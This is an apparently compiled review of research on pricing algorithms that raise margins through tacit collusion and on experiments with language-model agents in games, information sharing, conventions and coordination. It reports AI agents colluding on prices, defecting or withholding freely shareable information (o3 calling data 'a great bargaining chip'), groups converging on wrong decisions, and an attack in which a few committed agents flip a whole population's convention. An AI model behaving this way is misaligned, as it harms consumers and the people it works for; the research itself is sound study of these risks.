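Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands. If many of a brand's stations adopted, the head office had probably encouraged it, for reasons unrelated to any one station. The resulting estimate is that adoption raised margins by about 15%. This would be wrong if those head offices had changed something else about their stations at the same time.

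The researchers found that adopting the software raised margins only where stations had local competition. Software can also raise margins without collusion, by predicting demand better, but that should help a station with no local competitor too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. An earlier draft reports that in markets with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both adopted and did not change if only one did.

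The method affected some of the numbers. The draft, which used three habits instead of four, counted 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%. Both versions found that every station in a market had to adopt, which is the result most relevant to collusion.

The draft reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. From then on, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms had to learn that undercutting would not be profitable.

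This fits deterrence better than the behaviour of the simulated Q-learners, which reacted to price rises as well as cuts. But a station can match price cuts without learning anything. Shell, for example, had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the software spread. The timing also rules out the slow learning seen in the simulations. Even a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only 7,300 changes in a year, far fewer than the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' agents needed. If the stations' software did learn to avoid price wars, it must have learned much more efficiently or started with relevant knowledge.

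### Online retail

Online shops can raise prices with much simpler algorithms. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected prices at frequent intervals from five large online retailers. Two could change prices within the hour, one once a day and two only once a week. The faster retailers responded automatically to their rivals.

This difference in speed weakens competition. A retailer that sets prices weekly has little reason to cut them, because a rival that updates hourly can match the cut after perhaps one of the week's 168 hours. The faster retailer can then charge more too. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices rise even though every firm is competing as well as it can, and firms don't need to punish each other for undercutting a high price or learn anything for this to happen.

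On Amazon, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 popular products had automated their prices by 2015, according to a study that Calvano and colleagues cite. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites later research by Musolff that found repricing patterns there consistent with tacit collusion. But strange prices on Amazon can have simpler causes than collusion. Klein recounts how one seller of a biology textbook set its price 25% above a competitor's each day while the competitor matched it, until the price reached $23 million. The two algorithms were reacting to each other, but no one made money from it.

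### Why prices do not reveal the algorithm

The key tests in the simulations depend on control over the algorithms. Researchers forced a price cut while holding everything else fixed, erased agents' memories, gave them new partners and read their complete strategies. Field researchers can do none of this, and they can infer little from the prices firms charged about how the software would respond in situations that never arose. Developers also disclose little about how their products work, so the petrol study cannot establish whether any station used reinforcement learning. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that Q-learning in particular is widely used in real pricing.

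The field data show that margins rose in a real market with changing costs and human managers, which simulations cannot show. Competition authorities could combine the two kinds of evidence. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of the firm's industry, which they could never do with a human manager.

### When rivals buy the same pricing service

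A company that sells pricing software to several competitors can also coordinate their prices, as a cartel's organiser would, if it uses data from all of them to advise each one. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Clark and Ershov report that by 2023, tenants in the United States had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a similar case, plaintiffs accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of using shared software to keep room prices high.

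Such an arrangement is central design, whether or not courts find it legal, because one party outside the competing firms shapes all their prices. By contrast, each simulated Q-learner had its own table, learned only from its own profits and received no advice based on its rival's private data. They did all run the same learning rule, which may have made it easier for them to coordinate.

The data in the petrol study cannot show which of these situations occurred. The stations in a market may have used separate programs that learned to avoid price wars, or they may all have bought the same program from a supplier with access to all their data. Either situation would raise margins only where every station had adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which software each station uses, since the two cases call for different rules.

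## Language-model agents in dilemmas, free help and shared conventions

Unlike the Q-learners in the pricing experiments, language-model agents can play a game competently from the first round. In a typical experiment, a program describes the game in a prompt, asks each agent for a move and adds the outcome to the next prompt. The models' weights stay fixed, so an agent can adapt only to what is in its prompt. These experiments mainly show the habits that models learned from human text and what happens when agents with those habits interact.

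### Repeated games between two agents

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 144 two-player games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 earned the most overall. It got 99% of the highest possible score when both players' interests coincided, 87% in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, and 80% in games where the players gain by matching but prefer different options. In a dilemma, a player scores highest by defecting against a partner that cooperates, so a high score there is not a sign of cooperation.

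The researchers then examined a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one player defects. They paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that, earning 90 points to its partner's 10. If it had forgiven the partner and cooperated from the second round on, it would have earned 72 and the partner 82. Defecting therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54.

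This looks like grim trigger, and permanent defection is also an equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. But GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. An agent that cooperated only to avoid retaliation should respond to both. GPT-4 seems to have followed a fixed pattern rather than making the calculation that the theory describes, though it started cooperating again after a defection when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

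GPT-4 did worse at the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players each choose between football and ballet. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise both get nothing. People often alternate between the two options, which gives each player an average of 8.5. GPT-4 instead kept choosing the option that would give it 10. Against a partner that alternated, it matched only half the time, averaging 5 points to the partner's 3.5.

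GPT-4 had noticed the alternating pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round, or from the third when it only watched two other players. It began to take turns when they had it predict its partner's move before each choice. With this prompting, GPT-4 also coordinated better with human partners in an experiment with 195 people. Predicting a partner's moves and acting on the predictions are evidently separate abilities in such a model, so testing one is a poor way to assess the other.

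Other models behave differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people typically do. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated against partners that defected only occasionally. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also used the Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the game and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

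### Shared resources and reasoning models

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues moved from pairs to groups with GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that recovers only if they leave enough of it. Suppose five agents fish from a stock of 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. They can take 10 tonnes each indefinitely, but if each takes 20, no fish are left to breed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that agents in GovSim managed the resource better when their prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In the fishing example, an agent that imagines everyone taking 20 tonnes will see that the stock would disappear.

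More reasoning does not always bring more cooperation. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Experimenters have often tested them in a public goods game, a social dilemma for a group. For example, four agents each receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, so an agent gains by keeping its points. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20 points, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

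Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step or to reflect in a public goods game. They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. Piedrahita and colleagues also found in 2025 that reasoning models contributed less to public goods. An agent that works out the return on one contributed point will conclude that it should keep the point, even though a group of such agents does badly.

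Reasoning alone does not appear to determine how much a model cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varies between models from different companies and generations. In some of the games, every model played against the same 13 fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, so the differences between models there were not due to their partners.

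The goal in the prompt also matters. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) put five small open reasoning models into a simulated economy. Each agent uses energy whenever it generates text, earns energy by answering exam questions correctly, and shuts down when it has none left. It restarts only if another agent donates energy to it. Some agents were told to maximise their own energy, and others to maximise the group's total.

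With the group goal, agents began donating energy to revive others, and some gave away so much that they shut down too. Even with the selfish goal, agents rarely chose sabotage when the experimenters offered it as an option, though they gave one another some self-serving advice. The donations show that reasoning models will make sacrifices for a group when asked to serve it, but the group goal, like a shared reward, removed the conflict of interest.

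### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues tested whether a stated group goal is enough to make agents help one another when help is free. They used groups of ten agents that all ran on the same model. Between them, the agents held 100 pieces of information, and a public directory showed who held what. Each agent always had two tasks, each of which required four particular pieces. An agent could request any piece, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, as often as it liked and at no cost. Only the agent that submitted a task earned revenue from it, so sending information did not affect the sender's own revenue. The prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

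The best policy is for each agent to request everything it needs, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, one to collect the information and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached only 17% of that, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

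A low score could mean that agents withheld information or that they played badly. To separate the two, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- With requests automated, software asked every listed holder for every missing piece. The agents decided whether to reply, so a low score points to unwillingness.
- With replies automated, software truthfully answered every request. The agents decided what to ask for and when to submit, so a low score points to incompetence.

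The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

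Gemini 2.5 Flash shared freely but was bad at asking for information. By contrast, o3 and GPT-5-mini performed almost perfectly once software sent the information for them, so they could evidently do the rest of the work. Moderate withholding is enough to make performance collapse because every task needs four pieces of information. If each request has a 60% chance of success, all four succeed only 13% of the time, although agents can ask again later.

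The researchers also searched the private notes that the agents wrote each round. They found language of withholding or bargaining in about 39% of o3's notes, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and a sender lost nothing by giving information away. This habit may come from human writing about negotiation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may rationalise the agents' choices rather than explain them.

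The evidence of unwillingness is much weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and in ordinary play it answered 95% of requests. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, which should have made the game easier. In that condition it still answered 77% of requests but left nearly 40% of its completable tasks unsubmitted, up from about 5%. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Because agents still had to submit their own tasks, this half of the experiment does not isolate willingness as cleanly as the researchers intended.

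They tried three remedies:

- They added the best policy to the prompt. GPT-5-mini's output doubled, and o3's rose by 83%.
- They paid the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what the simple program achieved. GPT-5-mini's rose by 75%.
- They hid the other agents' revenues, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. Most of the weaker models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, perhaps because it had used this information to coordinate.

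Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help agents that lack competence and that bonuses help those that lack willingness. Their results only partly fit this conclusion. GPT-5-mini, which they consider unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of incompetence, gained only 21% from the instructions. The instructions told agents to answer requests, so they could also have affected willingness. Agents that share for a bonus are also no longer helping for free.

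The experiment weakens the claim that reasoning makes models selfish, since both o3 and the far more helpful Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models. Performance also did not increase with general capability, as measured by users' votes comparing models, but the study tested only eight models and could easily have missed a real relationship. With 20 agents instead of 10, the simple program completed nearly twice as many tasks, but DeepSeek-R1's total did not rise.

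### How a convention forms

Agents that all want to match can also fail because they have no agreed way of doing something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game to study how such a convention forms. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters as a name. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five encounters in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

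Matches were rare at first, but every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Agreement also emerged with up to 200 agents and with as many as 26 letters to choose from. The experimenters rewarded pairs for agreeing, so agreement within pairs was not emergent, but nobody asked for a convention across the whole population.

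Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. After a match it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched, which still favoured neither letter.

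A bias appeared in the third encounter. After two failures to match, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next with a probability of 85%, while an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q with a probability of only 45%. These probabilities would be equal if agents had no preference between the letters. Across all the likely histories, agents now chose M 56% of the time. Agents were therefore more likely to match on M, which made them repeat it, and the small preference grew until everyone used M. A test of single agents with empty memories would have missed this bias.

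In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in much larger groups, using socially loaded word pairs. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without running the model again.

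Groups could strengthen or reverse an individual agent's preference, or develop one where none existed. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Collective preferences also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations based on two models tended towards "her" and those based on the other two towards "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical tendencies.

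Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100, and essentially all groups of 1,000. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories decides it. A developer who tests only a handful of agents may therefore see varied outcomes from a system that will almost always reach the same one at full scale.

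### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention. After a population had agreed on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter had been established. The 2% figure represents a single agent in Llama 3 populations of 48. Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

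Overturning the letter that a population would usually have chosen by itself took more committed agents than overturning the less favoured one. Some Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it with no committed agents at all. For most models, a minority counted as successful only if it converted the population within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The results also point to a security risk, because an attacker who controlled a few agents might be able to change how a whole population behaves.

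### The majority force

In the naming game, an agent sees only its own encounters, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that can see everyone's current choice. *Science Advances* published a later version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. There are two meaningless options, and half the agents start with each. The experimenters pick one agent at a time, show it a list of the others' choices and ask which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing, and the prompt does not tell them to follow the majority.

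Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it always joins the majority.

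Suppose 30 of 50 agents support option A, so that m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If β = 3, the next agent chooses A with probability ½ [tanh(0.6) + 1] ≈ 0.77. This is higher than A's current 60% share, so the majority tends to grow. If β = 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. When the group is nearly evenly split, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so a small majority tends to grow only if β is greater than 1.

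Physicists use the same formula for a ferromagnet, a material such as iron whose atoms act as tiny magnets. In the simplest model, each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others, while heat disturbs the alignment. The majority force, β, corresponds to the inverse of temperature. When the magnet is hot, β is low and the atoms point in random directions. When it cools past a critical temperature, where β = 1, most of them line up. Once researchers have measured β for a group of language models, they can use the existing mathematics to predict what the group will do, though the comparison does not explain why a model follows the majority.

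A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily unanimity. If β = 1.5, a large group settles at about 93% on one side. To see what unanimity requires, suppose all N agents agree. The chance that the next agent nevertheless chooses the other option is about e^(−2β), so if every agent chose once, about N × e^(−2β) would dissent. That number is below one only if

β > ½ ln N,

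which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time needed to reach agreement grows slowly with the size of the group. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never becomes unanimous.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The two meet at the largest group size that can reliably agree. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tested. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures do not describe current models.

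De Marzo and colleagues also separated 150 Llama 3 70B agents by opinion after the agents failed to agree, and had each new group try again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and a group of 25 agreed quickly.

The limit generally rose with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and for the best models it exceeded the 150 to 300 people often given as the limit for informal human groups. The comparison is loose because people in such groups maintain relationships and pursue shared goals, while these agents only chose between two labels. De Marzo told Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

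The limits also depend on what agents can see. Flint and colleagues' populations nearly always reached agreement, even with thousands of members, although each agent remembered only five encounters. In the naming game, an agent usually has a short, consistent history once a convention takes hold, and it is rewarded for matching. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, an agent has to read a list that grows with the group, and it gets no reward for agreeing. The 30-agent limit for Llama 3 70B is therefore specific to that arrangement and does not apply to every group of such agents.

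Agents that follow the majority may do so even when it is wrong, which would defeat the purpose of having several agents check an answer. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which groups of individually well-behaved agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.

### Familiar games and sensitive wording

An agent that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may follow textbook advice, such as to defect or to play tit-for-tat, instead of showing how it would behave in an unfamiliar conflict. Researchers therefore disguise the game. Akata and colleagues labelled the moves with neutral letters, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used the colours blue and yellow. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language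 models*, avoided the game's usual wording. But a model may still recognise the dilemma from its payoffs. The free-help experiment is less prone to this problem because it has no famous solution.

Prompts can also change what an experiment measures. The prompts in the study with blue and yellow described agents as human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so the study tests how well models imitate people. In both naming-game studies, the experimenters had the model predict a player's next move and treated the prediction as the agent's own choice. Flint and colleagues did this partly to avoid triggering the models' safety training. But GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate in the Battle of the Sexes without acting on that prediction, so agents that had to choose for themselves might form conventions differently.

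Some findings depend more on the wording of the prompt than others. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, told a different cover story, or replaced points with dollars. The rate of mutual cooperation rose above 10% in only two versions, both with coins as the reward. The majority-force formula also held for the most advanced models under five different prompts. But when the options were "yes" and "no" instead of random letters, the models were so strongly biased towards "yes" that the formula no longer fitted.

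Every group in the free-help, naming and majority experiments consisted of copies of a single model. Copies share habits, which can make agreement easier but can also make them all fail in the same way, as when identical Claude agents defected simultaneously in an Anthropic experiment. Agents that belong to different people will often run on different models, and a group that mixes o3, which bargains, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shares freely, might behave quite differently from a group made up of only one of them.

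## Experiments on contact, roles and division of labour among language-model agents

In the free-help experiment, a public directory told each agent whom to ask for information, and the prompt told everyone to cooperate. Agents in real use may have neither. They may not know that other agents exist, and they may have no assigned roles. Cooperation then depends on whether they make contact, and division of labour depends on whether identical agents come to do different things.

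### Agents with a message board

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of one model separate workspaces. Each agent had eight hidden mathematical functions. It could test a limited number of inputs on each function, and then had to write code that predicted the output for new inputs. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own score. It also mentioned a shared message board, but did not describe the other agents or ask anyone to post.

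In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions but weren't told so. Each could test eight inputs per function, so pooling their results could have given them up to 40 data points per function. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting zero scores about 0.5. The table shows averages over ten runs for nine of the 13 models.

| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Change in score with the board |
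|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.65 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.63 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.62 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.60 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.50 | 0 | +0.01 |

Nine of the 13 models posted messages, but only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much from the board. Models that did better alone tended to post more. Ability cannot fully explain this difference, because Opus 5.5 never posted, while Terra, which did about as well alone, posted seven messages per run.

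Posting helps only if another agent reads the message in time to use it. Fable agents typically found the board empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, and only 4% of them read a message from another agent. In one run, Astra agents first shared results after using seven of their eight tests per function. Argon agents, given the same functions, asked one another to hold back their tests and then tried complementary inputs. They divided the work this way without being asked, but the evidence comes from a few runs that the researchers read by hand.

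Agents also communicated more when they had something useful to exchange. When Sol agents had 16 tests per function, they posted about 3.5 messages per run before any of them had read another's message, whether or not they shared any functions. After that, they posted another 31.8 messages if they shared all their functions and another 7.7 if they shared none. With 32 tests per function, the gains from the board largely disappeared.

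The words "shared message board" imply that someone else might be reading, so this experiment tests whether agents use a channel, not whether they look for one. In a second version, the researchers replaced the board with a shared folder containing a file in which a fictitious "Agent 006" asked others to pool their data. The prompt mentioned neither the folder nor any other agents, but it told each agent to explore every subdirectory and read what it found. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run in which they had four or eight tests per function. Luna agents never replied, although 149 of 150 came across the request. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to make contact.

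### Contact through a shared store

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four copies of a model no hint that other agents were present. Each copy had a short arithmetic task and a store where it could save values under names and look them up later. The prompt presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four shared it.

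Two of the four tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and another had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298. Both had to report C_A times C_B. The first agent could find that C_A is 39 and the second that C_B is 34, but neither could reach the answer, 1,326, without the other's result.

The table gives the percentage of valid runs in which each event happened. It covers the original version of the experiment, with 40 to 100 valid runs per model.

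| Model | An agent with half the problem saved something | An agent read another's entry | Both halves got the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| GPT-5 nano | 100 | 92 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69 | 53 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
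| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed mainly in whether they saved their results. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and found much the same pattern. In both versions, once an agent had seen another agent's entry listed in the store, some agent nearly always went on to read such an entry (493 of 501 runs). Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved anything in 100 runs, but when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, its agents solved the problem in every run.

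Whether agents read each other's entries depended largely on an ordinary line in the prompt, which told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". All the agents looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty. With this line, 99 of 100 Astra agents working on half a problem looked again after their partner had saved its result. Without it, none did, and the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50. The second researcher's version produced the same drop.

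The agents seem to have been keeping notes for themselves and looking up values that their task had named, and were probably not trying to communicate. When the researchers gave each agent a private store but kept the prompt the same, Astra agents solved none of the 50 problems, compared with 49 when they shared a store. They still saved results in all 50 runs, as they had with the shared store. The researchers also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had half a problem and read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another party, and none of those were Astra agents.

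Part of the help came from the labels C_A and C_B, which appeared in both halves of the problem, so an agent knew what to look for. The second researcher also tried a new wording, telling each agent that the other value was not given and letting it choose its own names for saved values. With this wording, Astra agents solved only 13 of 50 problems. They were using less reasoning than in the original experiment, but they had solved all 50 at that same setting with the original wording, so the new wording probably caused the drop.

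The new wording also produced false signs of contact. GPT-5 nano agents read another agent's value in 17 of 50 runs, mostly because several agents had saved values under the same generic name, such as "calc", and overwritten one another's data. None of these groups solved the problem. Logs of agents reading one another's data are therefore weak evidence of cooperation.

### Measuring a group that is more than its members

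In the shared-store experiment, the tasks determined which agent did what. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) instead used a game in which every agent has the same task, but the agents usually have to act differently from one another to win. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing.

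In a summary with the same title, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all react in the same way will alternate between the two forever. They can win if five guess 5 and five guess 6, but the rules don't specify who should guess which. The two programmers who must avoid picking the same job face a similar coordination problem.

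Riedl tested whether a group was coordinating with partial information decomposition, which separates the information agents provide individually from the information they provide only in combination. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to guess 2 or 3, and they win if their guesses add up to 5, which happens only when the guesses differ. Knowing either guess alone leaves the chance of a win at one half, but knowing both determines whether they win, so the guesses provide one bit only in combination.

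The method divides the information that two agents provide about an outcome into four parts:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either agent provides alone, and synergy is information that appears only when the two are combined. For the coin-tossers, the whole bit is synergy. Suppose that A and B both guess 2, move to 3 when the total is too low, and go back to 2 when it is too high. This pair never wins, and either agent's current guess is enough to predict what both will do next, so all of this information is redundant.

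The coin-tossers have synergy about the result of a round even though they don't coordinate. Riedl therefore measured how well two agents' current guesses predict their next ones. This measure is zero for the coin-tossers, because each toss is independent of the last. Riedl sorted the guesses into high and low, calculated the synergy for every pair in a group, and compared the results with the same calculation on shuffled records.

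Another test measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the whole group's next error, which shows whether their behaviour is connected to the goal. A statistical model checked whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or adjusted their guesses faster.

### Three prompts for one game

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt gave the rules and the agent's own past guesses, and advised it to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range still open.
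- The persona prompt added a short biography. One agent, for example, was a Serbian engineer in Berlin who liked classical music.
- The third prompt kept the persona and asked the agent to think about what others might guess.

Groups showed some synergy under all three prompts. Lasting differences between agents were more common with personas, and most common with the third prompt. But three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error only under the third prompt. Riedl's explanation is that personas gave agents different habits, and thinking about other agents led them to adjust those habits to the group's goal. Only the third prompt produced what Riedl calls goal-directed complementarity.

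The evidence that agents pursued the goal together is stronger than the evidence that they complemented one another. In the main test of synergy between pairs, 18% of groups with the third prompt had a significant result, compared with 37% with the plain prompt and 44% with personas. The third prompt did better than the other two only in stricter tests, such as one that sorted guesses into three levels and subtracted what simple binary search would produce. Guesses from three agents also predicted the group's error hardly better than guesses from the best pair among them.

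The third prompt also supplied much of the behaviour being tested. It instructed agents to consider whether others might be "guessing higher or lower" and to adapt their own adjustments "to complement the group". The complementary behaviour was therefore not emergent, although no prompt specified which agents should guess high. The content of the personas had no measurable effect on a group's success. The personas seem to have worked like the identity tags that help reinforcement-learning agents that share a network take different roles.

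The plain prompt is the fairer test of whether identical agents become different. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. Each cell gives the percentages for the plain, persona and third prompts in that order.

| Model | Groups that won | Groups whose agents differed consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 14 / 5.5 | 86 / 92 / 80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 / 59 / 61 | 68 / 77 / 86 |
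| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 / 75 / 71 | 64 / 77 / 86 |
| Qwen3 | 51 / 71 / 58 | 89 / 94 / 97 |

Even with the plain prompt, agents differed consistently in 64% to 89% of groups. Chance alone would produce this result in at most about 10% of groups, since a group counted if it passed either of two tests at the 5% level. One likely reason is that each agent sees only its own past guesses, so a random difference in an early round can carry over into later ones. Riedl attributes the differences under the plain prompt to random variation and temporary drift rather than stable roles.

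These differences did not necessarily help groups win. Llama 3.1 8B agents differed in 86% of groups with the plain prompt but won only 11% of games. Among GPT-4.1 groups, success did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and Gemini and Qwen3 groups won most often with personas alone. Riedl did find that groups were more likely to win if they had both more redundancy and more synergy in the first ten rounds, but neither alone predicted success. This fits the game, where agents need to respond to the same goal without all responding in the same way.

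Qwen3, a reasoning model, often got stuck. An agent told that 8 was too low and later that 9 was too high could keep rereading the instructions without ever settling on a guess. Riedl added a line telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. This may also have helped the groups win, because a group stops alternating between two totals if some members repeat their guesses.

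### A village and its division of labour

Simulated societies of language-model agents usually get their variety from roles, goals or incentives that the designers assign, as *TerraLingua* (2026) points out. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stable division of labour in a village where nobody assigned jobs. The village's 18 agents comprised two families of six and six agents without relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities, discussed what to produce, and each decided how to divide its time among three goods. Each community then pooled its goods and shared them out according to its members' preferences.

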